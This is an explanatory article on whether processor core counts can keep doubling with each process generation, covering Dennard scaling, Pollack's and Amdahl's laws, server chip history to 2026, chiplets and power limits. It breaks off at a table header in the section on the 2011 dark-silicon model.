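# Moore's law and multicore scaling: can core counts keep doubling with each process generation, and what follows for forecasts of AI compute

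## Cores, caches and process generations

Multicore scaling means putting more processing units, or cores, on a chip with each new generation of manufacturing technology. It became the chip industry's main way to make processors faster around 2005, when speeding up a single core every year began to produce too much heat. Many engineers then expected the number of cores per chip to double about every two years, in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at roughly that pace. Whether core counts can keep doubling matters for AI forecasts because the computation available for AI depends partly on how fast each chip improves.

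### What is on a chip

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a processor is a great many of them wired together. Manufacturers make processors on discs of silicon, then cut the discs into rectangular pieces called dies. A core is a unit of the processor that fetches and executes its own stream of instructions, so a chip with four cores can work on four programs at once, or on four parts of the same program. Makers of graphics processors (GPUs) use the word "core" for something much smaller. A clock signal paces each core, and the signal's frequency is the number of steps per second.

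Main memory sits on separate chips, and a single access can take hundreds of clock cycles. Processors therefore keep recently used data on the die, in a fast memory called cache. Designers build caches from SRAM cells, which normally use six transistors per bit. In September 2004, Intel demonstrated a multicore server processor, codenamed Montecito, with more than 1.7 billion transistors and 24 megabytes of cache (Intel 2004). At six transistors per bit, the cache alone comes to about 1.2 billion transistors, or some 70% of the total, so a chip's transistor count is a poor guide to how many cores it has or how large they are.

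A process generation, or node, is one step in manufacturing technology. It is named by a length in nanometres, such as 90, 65 or 45 nm, which once matched a measurable feature of the chip but is now a label. Each length in that sequence is about 0.7 times the previous one. A transistor that shrinks to 0.7 of its length and width takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so about twice as many fit on a die of the same size. In *Paul Otellini Keynote* (2006), Intel's chief executive described a two-year cycle, with 65 nm in 2005, 45 nm in the second half of 2007 and 32 nm around 2009.

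Moore's law began with a plot by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, of the number of components per chip from 1959 to 1965. The points fell on a nearly straight line on logarithmic paper, and he extended it from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975, a doubling every year. The forecast came true, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The 18-month figure still in circulation comes from his colleague David House, who was talking about chip speed at a time when clock frequencies were also rising. Bailey (2025), in *Parallel Programming*, a set of university lecture notes, gives 1.5 years for transistor density. Over ten years, a two-year doubling time multiplies the count by 32 and an 18-month doubling time by about 100, so the choice matters a good deal for extrapolation. Moore's law concerns only density, and Bailey warns against the common mistake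 of reading it as a prediction about clock speed.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For some thirty years the mistake did little harm, because speed came along with density. The reason is Dennard scaling. In the early 1970s Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and its supply voltage by the same factor, the electric field inside it stays constant and it goes on working reliably. The power a transistor draws when it switches is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage by a given amount), V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. One generation changes the terms as follows:

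- Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, and so does voltage.
- The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, which allows a frequency about 1.4 times as high.
- Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half.

If a chip has twice as many transistors as its predecessor and each uses half the power, total power stays the same. About every two years, manufacturers could therefore double the transistor count and raise the frequency by about 40% without better cooling.

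Dennard scaling broke down around the 90 nm generation, in the first half of the 2000s, when transistors went on shrinking but the supply voltage very nearly stopped falling. As the supply voltage falls, the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on has to fall too, or the transistor becomes slow. But transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. On a chip with hundreds of millions of transistors, this leakage became a substantial part of the total power. The insulating layer inside each transistor had also become too thin to shrink at the old rate.

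If voltage stays constant in the formula and frequency still rises by a factor of 1.4, a smaller transistor draws 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 times the power of the old one, or about the same amount. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore draws about twice the power. If the designer keeps the frequency constant too, each transistor draws 0.7 times the old amount and the chip still draws 1.4 times as much. After a few such generations under a fixed power budget, some of the chip has to stay switched off, a condition that engineers later named dark silicon.

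In Bailey's figures, clock speeds rose from 100 MHz in 1995 to 3 GHz in 2002, a factor of 30 in seven years, but only to 4 GHz by 2009, a gain of a third in the next seven. The industry's joint technology roadmap of 2005 still projected that clocks would pass 10 GHz in 2008 and 15 GHz in 2010. It is an early example of a hardware forecast that extended a trend after the physics behind it had changed. Intel cancelled Tejas, a planned Pentium 4, because of its power consumption, according to slides from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). In September 2004 Otellini, then Intel's president, said that the company would put multicore processors "up and down our product line-up".

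More cores were attractive because slowing a core down reduces its power use more than its speed. According to Shekhar Borkar's 2007 Intel paper *Thousand Core Chips*, a core running at half its maximum frequency needs only about 0.7 of the voltage, and so draws 25% of the power. If the work divides neatly among them, two such cores can do the work of the original at half the power, and four can do twice the work at the same power. In a slide on what he called the gigascale dilemma, Borkar described a huge transistor capacity that power had made unusable, and listed "multi everywhere" among the remedies.

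### Pollack's rule

Another argument for many cores concerns area as much as power. Fred Pollack, also of Intel, noticed that when the company's designers made a core larger within the same process technology, its performance grew only as the square root of its area, so doubling the logic in a core made it about 40% faster. The extra transistors go into circuits that look ahead in a single stream of instructions for work they can start early, and each stream contains a limited amount of such work.

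Borkar estimates that using the same transistors for another core instead would increase the chip's performance by 70 to 80%. The advantage grows as the cores get smaller. If a designer divides a fixed area A into N equal cores, each core has performance √(A/N), and their total performance is N × √(A/N) = √(N × A). In Borkar's example, a chip has one billion transistors for logic, enough for 10 cores of 100 million transistors, 100 cores of 10 million or 1,000 cores of one million. If one of the largest cores has a performance of 1, the totals are 10, about 32 and 100, respectively.

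Borkar writes that total throughput rises linearly with the number of small cores. That holds if the chip gets more cores of the same size. On a fixed area, Pollack's rule implies that throughput rises with the square root of the number of cores, so a hundred times as many cores give ten times the throughput. The rule is an empirical fit to Intel designs that had grown larger over the years, and applying it to cores a hundredth of the size is an extrapolation. It also leaves out the wiring that connects the cores. Borkar estimated that with very small cores the network on the die alone would need about 150 watts, more than the whole power budget of an ordinary processor at the time.

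### Amdahl's law

All these totals assume that every core has something to do. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that most programs contain some steps that have to happen one after another, and that extra processors do nothing for these. If s is the share of the running time that is serial and N the number of cores, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 95% of a program's work can run in parallel, s is 0.05. The program runs 9.1 times as fast on 16 cores as on one, 15.4 times as fast on 64 cores, and 17.4 times as fast on 128. Doubling from 64 to 128 cores therefore increases its speed by only 13%. The speedup always stays below 20 because adding cores doesn't shorten the serial 5% of the work.

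Pollack's rule implies that dividing a chip into smaller cores raises its total throughput, but Amdahl's law limits the benefit, because the serial part of a program runs on one core and runs slowly if that core is small. Borkar compared three designs with equal cache, equal power and 720 million logic transistors each: 12 large cores, 48 medium cores at half the speed of a large one, and 144 small cores at about 0.3 of its speed. The small cores have the highest total throughput, about 43 times that of a single large core, compared with 12 times for the large cores. But on a program with 5% serial work, the 12 large cores are 7.7 times as fast as a single large core, and the 144 small cores only 5.3 times as fast. By the same calculation, the small cores beat the large ones only if the serial share is below about 2.5%.

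Borkar knew this and answered that computers run several applications at a time. In his comparison, chips with smaller cores perform better relative to those with larger cores as the number of simultaneous applications rises from one to eight. A designer can also mix core sizes. If a program is 10% serial, a chip with 100 small cores gives a speedup of 9.2. Replacing ten of those cores with one large core that is twice as fast, and running the serial part on it, raises the speedup to 16.7.

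The computer scientist John Gustafson gave a deeper reply. Amdahl's formula holds the problem size fixed, but people with bigger machines tend to take on bigger problems. If the parallel part of the work grows with the number of cores and the serial part does not, 128 cores with a serial share of 5% get through about 122 times as much work as one core in the same time. The benefit of extra cores therefore depends on the work, and ranges from almost none to nearly proportional to their number. A word processor is close to Amdahl's case, and a search through a very large dataset is close to Gustafson's.

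### The expectation that cores would double

By the middle of the decade, the industry had reasons to stop making cores faster and to prefer many small ones, and transistor counts were still doubling every two years. Some engineers therefore spoke of a new Moore's law, in which the number of cores per chip would double with each process generation while clock rates stayed about the same.

Intel repeatedly predicted large increases in core counts, with varying precision. *Intel Looks to Multicore Future* (Hachman, 2005) reported that Intel researchers at the company's developer forum in March 2005 talked of processors with tens or even hundreds of cores by 2015. A year later, Intel (2006) announced a research programme of more than 80 projects on platforms with tens to hundreds of cores. If a chip had two cores in 2005 and that number doubled every two years, it would have had 64 in 2015.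 That is consistent with "tens" but well below "hundreds", which designers could reach only by making the cores smaller as well as more numerous.

In September 2006 Otellini showed the forum a prototype with 80 cores on one die, able to perform a trillion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) per second. He expected that speed to be commercially available within five years, but did not commit Intel to selling 80 cores. Intel (2006) was more cautious in its press release of the same day, putting any commercial application "years away". It also said that the cores used their own simple instruction set and were incompatible with Intel's architecture, so they could not have run ordinary PC software. The chip was built to test ways of moving data between cores and memory, and it is weak evidence of how many full processor cores a die could soon hold.

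Borkar gave the most specific numbers at the same forum, according to The Register's *Intel orders software makers to obey Moore's Law* (2006). He sketched three possible chips for 2012 and the same three a generation later, and stressed that these were theoretical, not a roadmap.

| | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Cache | 48 MB | 96 MB |
| Power | 100 W | 100 W |
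| Large cores (Pentium 4 type) | 12 | 24 |
| Medium cores (Intel's Core design of 2006) | 48 | 96 |
| Small cores (original Pentium type) | 144 | 288 |

Everything in this projection doubles except power, which stays at 100 watts. The forecast core count varies by a factor of twelve, depending on the assumed core size. The constant power is the more doubtful assumption. If twice as many cores of the same design share the same power budget, each must draw half as much power as before. Dennard scaling used to provide that improvement but no longer did.

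In *Thousand Core Chips*, published the next year, Borkar estimated that a 300 mm² die full of conventional large cores would eventually draw almost 1,000 watts. That is over 300 watts per square centimetre, and Bailey gives about 150 as the most that ordinary cooling can remove. Borkar called that power draw unreasonable, so he proposed replacing a few large cores with hundreds or thousands of small ones. Many of the small cores would still have to run at half speed, and he estimated that the die would then draw about 300 watts, and one a third of the size about 100 watts. He also wanted memory stacked directly on the processor, because a conventional memory connection would use about 25 watts to carry 100 gigabytes per second.

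He took the supply of transistors for granted, and his figures for it are not quite consistent. The text predicts 100 billion transistors on a 300 mm² die by 2015. The accompanying chart shows about 1.5 billion for logic, plus 100 megabytes of cache, which would need only about 5 billion more. That total of about 6.5 billion is much closer to the 8 billion he gave in a 2006 talk.

In December 2006, *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a report from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and the neighbouring national laboratory (LBNL), reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. David Patterson and John Shalf, who co-wrote it, discussed their position in HPCwire's interview *Confronting Parallelism*. Patterson said that the target should be hundreds to thousands of simple cores per chip, "not four or eight", because simple cores deliver the most computation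 per watt and per dollar, assuming that anyone can program them. Shalf cited existing chips, including a Cisco network processor with 192 cores and an Nvidia GPU with 128 (as GPU makers count cores). His own paper, *The New Landscape of Parallel Computer Architecture*, predicted that the conventional approach of two, four or eight cores would reach a performance plateau. The LBNL slides add that IBM was quoting yields of only 10 to 20% on its eight-processor Cell chip, and that on the most advanced designs, the teams that checked a processor for errors had grown larger than the teams that designed it. A small core copied many times eases both problems, partly because a chip can carry a few spares.

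Shalf, one of the Berkeley authors, said that future gains in performance would depend on doubling the parallelism of computers of every size every 18 months, which is faster than one doubling per process generation. This is a requirement for performance to keep its old pace, and it leaves open whether the requirement would be met. In the interview, Shalf quoted his co-author Kurt Keutzer, who called the move to parallel chips "actually a retreat from even greater challenges". Patterson compared the industry to a quarterback who has thrown a desperate long pass while nobody is yet running to catch it. He feared that customers would see less and less reason to buy new computers if programmers failed to use the cores. Borkar also called on programmers to keep up, saying at the Intel forum that "software engineers have to follow Moore's Law."

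Moore's law describes the number of components on a die. Doubling transistors, doubling cores and doubling performance are separate claims, and each can fail even when the one before it holds. A manufacturer may double the transistors but use them for cache or bigger cores, without adding cores. A designer may double the cores on a die of fixed size and technology by halving the area of each core, which raises throughput by 41% under Pollack's rule. Even if a chip doubles both its transistors and its full-size cores, from 64 to 128, with no limit on power, a program with 5% serial work runs only 13% faster.

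## How core counts in server processors have grown since 2005

Server processors are the fairest test of whether core counts kept doubling, because a server runs many programs at once for many users and can use extra cores that a home computer would leave idle. AMD and Intel sold their first dual-core server processors in 2005. In late 2026 their largest models have 256 and 288 cores, about a tenth of what doubling every two years would have produced.

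Counting cores has become harder over the same period. A server processor used to be one die in a protective package. Most now contain several dies, so the number of cores per package and the number per die can move in different directions. AMD has also sold server chips with smaller cores since 2023, and Intel has since 2024. AMD's "dense" cores run the same programs as its full-size ones but have a more compact layout and reach lower clock speeds. Intel's "efficiency" cores are a separate, simpler design.

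### The record

These are the full-size cores, and each generation's code name is in quotation marks. The count excludes dies that only handle memory and input/output.

| Year | Processor | Process | Dies with cores | Cores per die | Cores per package | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | AMD Opteron, dual-core | 90 nm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 95 W |
| 2006 | Intel Xeon "Clovertown" | 65 nm | 2 | 2 | 4 | 120 W |
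| 2008 | Intel Xeon "Dunnington" | 45 nm | 1 | 6 | 6 | 130 W |
| 2010 | AMD Opteron "Magny-Cours" | 45 nm | 2 | 6 | 12 | 140 W |
| 2011 | AMD Opteron "Interlagos" | 32 nm | 2 | 8 | 16 | 140 W |
| 2014 | Intel Xeon "Ivy Bridge" | 22 nm | 1 | 15 | 15 | 155 W |
| 2016 | Intel Xeon "Broadwell" | 14 nm | 1 | 24 | 24 | 165 W |
| 2017 | Intel Xeon "Skylake" | 14 nm | 1 | 28 | 28 | 205 W |
| 2017 | AMD Epyc "Naples" | 14 nm | 4 | 8 | 32 | 180 W |
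| 2019 | AMD Epyc "Rome" | 7 nm | 8 | 8 | 64 | 225 W |
| 2021 | Intel Xeon "Ice Lake" | 10 nm | 1 | 40 | 40 | 270 W |
| 2022 | AMD Epyc "Genoa" | 5 nm | 12 | 8 | 96 | 360 W |
| 2024 | AMD Epyc "Turin" | 4 nm | 16 | 8 | 128 | 500 W |
| 2024 | Intel Xeon "Granite Rapids" | Intel 3 | 3 | about 43 | 128 | 500 W |
| 2026 | AMD Epyc "Venice" | 2 nm | 8 | 12 | 96 | 500 W |
| 2027 (due) | Intel Xeon "Diamond Rapids" | Intel 18A-P | 16 | 16 | 256 | – |

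The 16 cores of 2011 are a generous count, because each pair shared one floating-point unit. The chips with smaller cores have a much shorter history:

| Year | Processor | Process | Dies with cores | Cores per die | Cores per package | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AMD Epyc "Bergamo" | 5 nm | 8 | 16 | 128 | 360 W |
| 2024 | Intel Xeon "Sierra Forest" | Intel 3 | 1 | 144 | 144 | 330 W |
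| 2024 | AMD Epyc "Turin", dense | 3 nm | 12 | 16 | 192 | 500 W |
| 2026 | Intel Xeon "Clearwater Forest" | Intel 18A | 12 | 24 | 288 | 450 W |
| 2026 | AMD Epyc "Venice", dense | 2 nm | 8 | 32 | 256 | 600 W |

AMD lists 256 cores and 600 watts for its largest model, the Epyc 9996. AMD announced the start of Venice shipments in November 2026, according to *256 ядер, 1 ГБ кэша, архитектура Zen 6 и прирост IPC* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Intel lists 288 cores at 450 watts for the Xeon 6990E+, and 550 watts for a version with a higher base clock. The older Xeon 6 line had at most 128 full-size cores or, for ordinary customers, 144 efficiency cores, according to heise online's *Server CPU*.

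Intel's next full-size chip, Diamond Rapids, will have up to 256 cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores*. It was not yet on sale in November 2026. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, reported that two partners displayed the chip at a supercomputing show, one of them in a running server, and that its launch was still due in 2027.

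Sources disagree about the maximum number of full-size cores in AMD's Venice and Turin processors. For Venice, XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026) gives 96, down from 128 in Turin, the previous generation, while Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* gives 128. The cache sizes favour 96. The 128-core Venice model has 512 MB of shared cache, which matches four dense dies at 128 MB each but no whole number of full-size dies at 48 MB each. For Turin, TweakTown's *AMD confirms next-gen EPYC 'Venice' Zen 6 CPU has 256 cores* lists 96 full-size cores on 16 dies, but 16 dies with eight cores each have 128.

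Processors that use the Arm instruction set, which most phones also use, have reached similar core counts. The start-up Ampere announced one with 192 cores in 2023. Not every designer aims for more cores, though. Nvidia's Vera, built to work alongside the company's GPUs, has 88 cores at 450 watts, according to AMD, a competitor.

Core count is also a poor guide to speed when comparing different designs. Each AMD core works on two streams of instructions at a time and each Intel efficiency core on one, so AMD's 192-core chip handles 384 streams and Intel's 288-core chip handles 288. Intel claims its chip performs about 30% better per stream. HotHardware's *Intel Unveils 18A-Built Xeon 6+ Data Center CPUs* points out that AMD's chip has 33% more streams, so by Intel's numbers AMD's chip is slightly faster despite having 96 fewer cores.

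### Doubling times per package and per die

Going from 2 cores in 2005 to 288 in 2026 takes 7.2 doublings, or one every 2.9 years. Doubling every two years would have given about 2,900 cores.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per package, any core size | 2005–2026 | 2 to 288 | 2.9 years |
| Per package, full-size | 2005–2024 | 2 to 128 | 3.2 years |
| Per package, full-size | 2017–2024 | 32 to 128 | 3.5 years |
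| Per die, full-size | 2005–2017 | 2 to 28 | 3.2 years |
| Per die, full-size | 2017–2024 | 28 to about 43 | about 11 years |

The maximum core count grew unevenly. It rose from 2 in 2005 to 12 in 2010, a doubling time of 1.9 years, so the forecast was accurate up to 2010. It then took seven years to reach 32. AMD had almost left the server market for part of that time, so weak competition may explain some of the slowdown. AMD returned in 2017 with four dies in a package and moved to eight in 2019, doubling the maximum in two years.

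In 2005, Intel's researchers talked of tens or even hundreds of cores by 2015. Intel's largest Xeon in 2015 had 18. One of the three versions of Borkar's 2006 sketch was closer. It described a chip for 2012 with 4 billion transistors, 12 large cores and 48 MB of cache, at 100 watts. The largest Ivy Bridge Xeon, released in early 2014, had 4.3 billion transistors, 15 cores and 37.5 MB of cache, at 155 watts. Borkar was about right on transistors and cores, but his date was two years early and his power figure was too low.

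Intel also built something close to Borkar's small-core design. The Xeon Phi, an accelerator card released in 2012, had 60 cores derived from the original Pentium and drew 225 watts, whereas Borkar had projected 144 such cores at 100 watts. The comparison is slightly unfair to him because Intel had added wide arithmetic units to each core. For ordinary servers, however, Intel used its transistors for a few large cores, which is the main reason forecasts of hundreds of cores failed for another decade.

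Up to 2017, the highest core count on a single die grew about as fast over the long run as the highest count in a package. Over the next seven years, the highest number of full-size cores on one die rose by about half, while the highest number per package quadrupled. In Diamond Rapids, the count per die drops to 16, although the package holds twice as many cores as its predecessor.

Core-count growth is closer to the old expectation when measured by process generation, because generations now take longer than two years. AMD's maximum core count per package rose by a factor of 128 over the nine steps from 90 nm to 2 nm (65, 45, 32, 22, 14, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm), or about 1.7 per step. The core count of Intel's largest die also grew by a factor of 1.7 per step from 90 nm to 14 nm. It then rose 43% at 10 nm and about 7% in the move to Intel 3.

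Cores per die is an imperfect measure of technical progress because it also depends on how large a manufacturer makes its dies and cores. From 2017 to 2024, AMD kept eight full-size cores on a die across four process labels, using the denser transistors to make the cores more capable and the dies smaller. Sierra Forest, by contrast, has 144 efficiency cores on one die. If those are counted as equal to the cores of 2005, the number of cores per die has doubled every 3.1 years with no slowdown.

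### Transistor density by node

The number of cores in a package follows from an identity:

cores per package = number of dies × area per die × transistor density ÷ transistors per core

Here "transistors per core" means all the transistors in the package divided by the number of cores, so it includes each core's share of cache, memory controllers and wiring. The identity is true by definition, and it shows which factors can raise the core count. If density still doubled every generation, a designer could double the cores on a die of fixed size without changing anything else.

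Manufacturers now claim much less than that. They usually quote one figure for logic (the circuits that compute) and sometimes a lower one for a typical whole chip, because cache memory has almost stopped shrinking. The gains below are the companies' own claims.

| Step | Logic alone | Whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 7 nm to 5 nm | 1.8 | – |
| TSMC 5 nm to 3 nm (N3E version) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| TSMC 3 nm (N3E) to 2 nm (N2) | – | up to 1.15 |
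| TSMC 2 nm (N2) to A14, planned for 2028 | 1.2 | – |
| Intel 7 to Intel 4 | 2.0 | – |
| Intel 3 to Intel 18A | – | up to 1.3 |
| Intel 18A to Intel 14A, planned | – | 1.3 |
| Needed to double cores on a fixed die | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The figure for TSMC's 2 nm process, which is used to make AMD's Venice cores, comes from Jacobs, *AMD's 256 core Epyc Venice enters production on TSMC's 2nm node*. Intel 4 is the only step in the table that doubles density, and it does so only for logic. It came after Intel had used variants of its 10 nm process for about four years. A typical whole chip that moves from TSMC's 5 nm process to its 2 nm process becomes about 1.5 times as dense (1.3 × 1.15) over two generations, whereas two doublings would make it 4 times as dense.

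The newest process step raises transistor density by 15%, so doubling the core count requires a further factor of 1.74 from a larger total area of silicon or fewer transistors per core.

### From two cores to 256

AMD's first dual-core Opteron had 233 million transistors on a single 199 mm² die, or about 1.2 million per square millimetre and 117 million per core. Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores* gives 203 billion transistors for Venice, or 793 million per core for the 256-core version.

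Total transistors therefore rose by a factor of about 870. The contributions of density and area can be estimated from AMD's Rome processor of 2019, whose dimensions are known. It has eight core dies of 74 mm² and one input/output die of 416 mm², with 39.5 billion transistors in all, or about 39 million per square millimetre. Multiplying this density by the claimed density gains from 7 nm to 2 nm (1.8 × 1.6 × 1.15 = 3.3) gives about 130 million per square millimetre for Venice. This is probably too high, since two of the three gains apply only to logic and the input/output dies use an older 6 nm process. The resulting estimate of silicon area, about 1,560 mm², is therefore more likely too low than too high.

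| | Opteron, 2005 | Rome, 2019 | Venice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies, including input/output | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Average area per die | 199 mm² | 112 mm² | about 156 mm² (estimate) |
| Transistors per mm² | 1.2 million | 39 million | about 130 million (estimate) |
| Transistors per core | 117 million | 617 million | 793 million |
| Cores | 2 | 64 | 256 |

On these numbers, density contributed by far the most to the growth in core counts. Between the Opteron and Venice, density rose about 110-fold and the total area of silicon about eightfold. The cores, with their caches and other circuits, also grew, which reduced the gain by a factor of 6.8. In doublings, density added 6.8 and area 3.0, while core size subtracted 2.8, leaving the seven doublings from 2 cores to 256.

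Nine doublings would have raised density by a factor of 512, so density fell short of the old rule by a factor of four to five. The extra silicon more than made up for this shortfall. Had AMD also kept the number of transistors per core at its 2005 level, the package would hold about 1,700 cores. Much of the gap between the forecast of thousands of cores and the actual count therefore comes from the designers' choice to use more transistors per core. That choice was sensible for most buyers, because a 2005 core would be very slow by current standards. Some of the added transistors went into cache. Venice has 4 MB of shared cache per core, which takes about 200 million transistors, more than an Opteron core and its share of the rest of the die.

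The balance between density and area has changed in recent years. Between Rome and Venice, the core count rose by a factor of 4. Density contributed a factor of at most 3.3 and area a factor of at least 1.5, while each core grew by 28%. Most of the recent growth in core count still depends on density, but the largest density gain came early in that period, at 5 nm, and the smallest came at 2 nm.

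### The reticle limit and chiplets

Lithography limits the simplest way to add area, which is to make the die bigger. A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern on the silicon by shining light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle. It can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which caps a die at 858 mm². Intel's 28-core die of 2017 already measured almost 700 mm², leaving little room to grow. The newest machines, with "high-NA" optics that print finer detail, expose only half that area, 429 mm², so chips that depend on them will have to use smaller dies or join two exposures.

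Manufacturers also have an economic reason to stay below the limit, because larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Defects occur roughly at random across the silicon, and in the simplest model the share of dies without defects is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. With an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of 100 mm² dies have no defects, compared with 45% of 800 mm² dies. Manufacturers can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip with the remaining cores, which reduces the losses but doesn't eliminate them.

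Chiplets avoid both problems. A manufacturer makes several small dies, tests them, and joins the good ones in a package. AMD estimated in 2017 that the four dies of its Naples processor cost about 40% less than a single die with the same functions would have. The four dies needed about 10% more silicon, 852 mm² instead of 777 mm², because each one carries circuits for communicating with the others.

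Stacking dies adds area vertically. Intel's Clearwater Forest has 12 core dies on top of three base dies that hold shared cache and memory logic, with two input/output dies alongside, according to Jacobs in *Intel launches Xeon 6+ Clearwater Forest with 288 E-cores on 18A node*. Small silicon bridges in the package link the parts. Diamond Rapids has 16 core dies, four base dies and two dies that connect them, according to Tom's Hardware. The cores and the base underneath use different processes, so Intel can reserve its newest and most expensive process for the cores. Both designs still have only one layer of cores, and a second layer would have to pass its heat through the first.

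Chiplets have drawbacks. Diamond Rapids has 22 dies to make, test and attach. If each attachment worked 99.5% of the time, again an illustrative figure, about one package in ten would fail, and the good dies in it would be lost. Chiplets also don't reduce the power the transistors draw. Gai writes in *Is Moore's law dead?* that they may slightly increase it, since power depends on the total number of transistors.

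Splitting a processor into several dies also adds delay, because signals take longer to travel between dies than within one, and cores on different dies have to exchange data when they share work. The first Epyc did well when its cores could work independently, but it fell behind Intel's Xeons in database tasks because of slower access to cache. Later designs have reduced the delay, and it matters little to a customer who rents out each core separately. But a program that shares data across all 256 cores gains less from the last hundred than from the earlier ones.

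### Room for further growth

Packaging is the strongest reason to expect core counts to keep rising. Combining several dies in one package lets the total silicon area exceed the reticle limit, which is the largest area one exposure can pattern. The silicon in Venice, at an estimated 1,560 mm² or more, is already about twice that limit. Intel's plan to double its full-size cores from 128 to 256 in a single step also relies on packaging.

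Stacking could in principle add far more. An article in the magazine Asterisk from around 2023 forecast that advanced packaging and 3D designs would improve transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. That looks optimistic, because the transistor count of AMD's largest package grew only 5.1-fold in the seven years to 2026, and part of that growth came from added area rather than density.

Smaller cores have also raised core counts. The dense version of Venice fits 256 cores in the same number of core dies that hold 96 full-size cores, though the dense cores reach only 4.1 GHz, compared with 5 GHz or more for the full-size ones. Designers can make the switch from full-size to dense cores only once. Shrinking cores by as much again would mean removing more from each one, which would slow the serial part of any program, and by Amdahl's law extra cores can't make up for that.

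For now, there is demand for server processors with many cores, because cloud companies rent out servers by the core and their customers' programs mostly run independently. AI has added to this demand. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, runs on GPUs, but its software tools run on ordinary processors, usually in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Intel presents this as a reason to buy processors with many cores.

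Intel measured how many agent sandboxes a processor could start at once before the delay exceeded 200 milliseconds. Three chips with 128, 192 and 288 cores could start between 246 and 313. The largest chip had 125% more cores than the smallest, but the best result was only 27% higher than the worst. This is modest evidence that more cores help run agents. However, starting a sandbox is only part of an agent's work, and a test of sustained throughput might show a larger benefit from extra cores.

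The most serious counterargument is cost, though the evidence is mixed. Asterisk, using data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, in 2011, and has risen since. Gai reports that a square millimetre of working silicon cost about four times as much at 7 nm as at 45 nm. But an AMD processor made at 45 nm had about 2.6 million transistors per square millimetre, while the core dies of Rome, made at 7 nm, had 51 million. Density rose about twentyfold, so each transistor cost about a fifth as much. Some of that fall must have come before 28 nm, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

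List prices provide a rougher check that extends to the present. In 2017 AMD's 32-core Epyc 7601 cost $4,200 and contained 19.2 billion transistors, or 4.6 million per dollar. The 256-core Epyc 9996 costs $14,904, which gives 13.6 million per dollar. Transistors per dollar therefore tripled in nine years, a doubling time of a little under six years, without adjusting for inflation. The newer processor has eight times as many cores at 3.5 times the price, so the price per core fell from $131 to $58, and cores per dollar had a doubling time of slightly under eight years. List prices include AMD's profit, and large customers negotiate discounts, so these figures don't measure manufacturing cost. They do suggest that transistors have kept getting cheaper, but far more slowly than their number per processor has grown.

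Processor packages have grown slowly. A larger package is harder to keep flat and takes up more of the circuit board. The package AMD introduced in 2022 measures 72 by 75.4 mm, only 23% more area than the one it used from 2017. AMD's largest core count rose from 64 in the old package to 192 in the new one, so nearly all of the increase came from fitting more cores into a given package area.

A server processor also needs room for its connections to memory. Each memory channel, an independent path between processor and memory, needs its own set of contacts and its own memory modules on the board. Naples had eight channels for 32 cores, and Venice has 16 for 256, so each channel now serves 16 cores instead of four. Memory bandwidth per core fell from about 5.3 gigabytes per second in Naples to about 3 in the dense version of Turin. Faster memory raises it in Venice to 6.4 with a new type of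 module that interleaves data from two sets of memory chips, or to 4 with standard modules.

AMD's own benchmarks, published by Tom's Hardware, suggest that memory bandwidth had become a constraint. Venice has 33% more cores than the dense Turin and nearly three times the memory bandwidth. It handled 18% more requests in a web server test, less than the increase in cores, but was 73% faster in a data-heavy AI benchmark. The cores also improved, so bandwidth can't explain the whole 73% gain, but the gain is hard to explain without it. The next doubling of cores will require another doubling of bandwidth to keep bandwidth per core constant, through either more channels or another new type of memory.

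AMD plans new server generations for 2028 and 2030, according to XPU.pub. If the maximum core count keeps doubling every 2.9 years, it will reach about 740 in 2030, or 2.6 times the 288 of 2026. Two more process steps, each raising density by 20 to 30%, would provide a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.7 would have to come from more silicon per package or smaller cores. If the core count instead doubled with each of the two generations, it would reach about 1,150, and the remaining factor would be 2.7.

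## How a fixed power budget limits the number of active cores

Packaging gives designers room for more cores, but the chip's power budget limits how many can run at once. With a constant budget, the number of active cores can double with each process generation only if power per core halves, as Dennard scaling once allowed.

By 2010 forecasters expected smaller savings in power per core. The industry's joint roadmap implied a cut of 35% per generation, and a more conservative projection by Borkar implied 23%. At constant power, a 35% cut allows 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54 times as many cores per generation, and a 23% cut allows 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.30 times as many. Over five generations, the same area would hold 32 times as many cores, but the same power would run only 8.6 times as many under the roadmap or 3.7 times as many under Borkar's projection, leaving the rest as dark silicon.

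### The 2011 model

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, extended this arithmetic into a full projection by combining models of transistors, single cores and whole chips. They asked whether a processor in 2024 would have 32 times the performance of one from 2008, as five doublings would imply.

The transistor model has two scenarios. All values are relative to 45 nm.

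| Process | Roadmap: frequency | Roadmap: voltage | Roadmap: power per core | Conservative: frequency | Conservative: voltage | Conservative: power per core |
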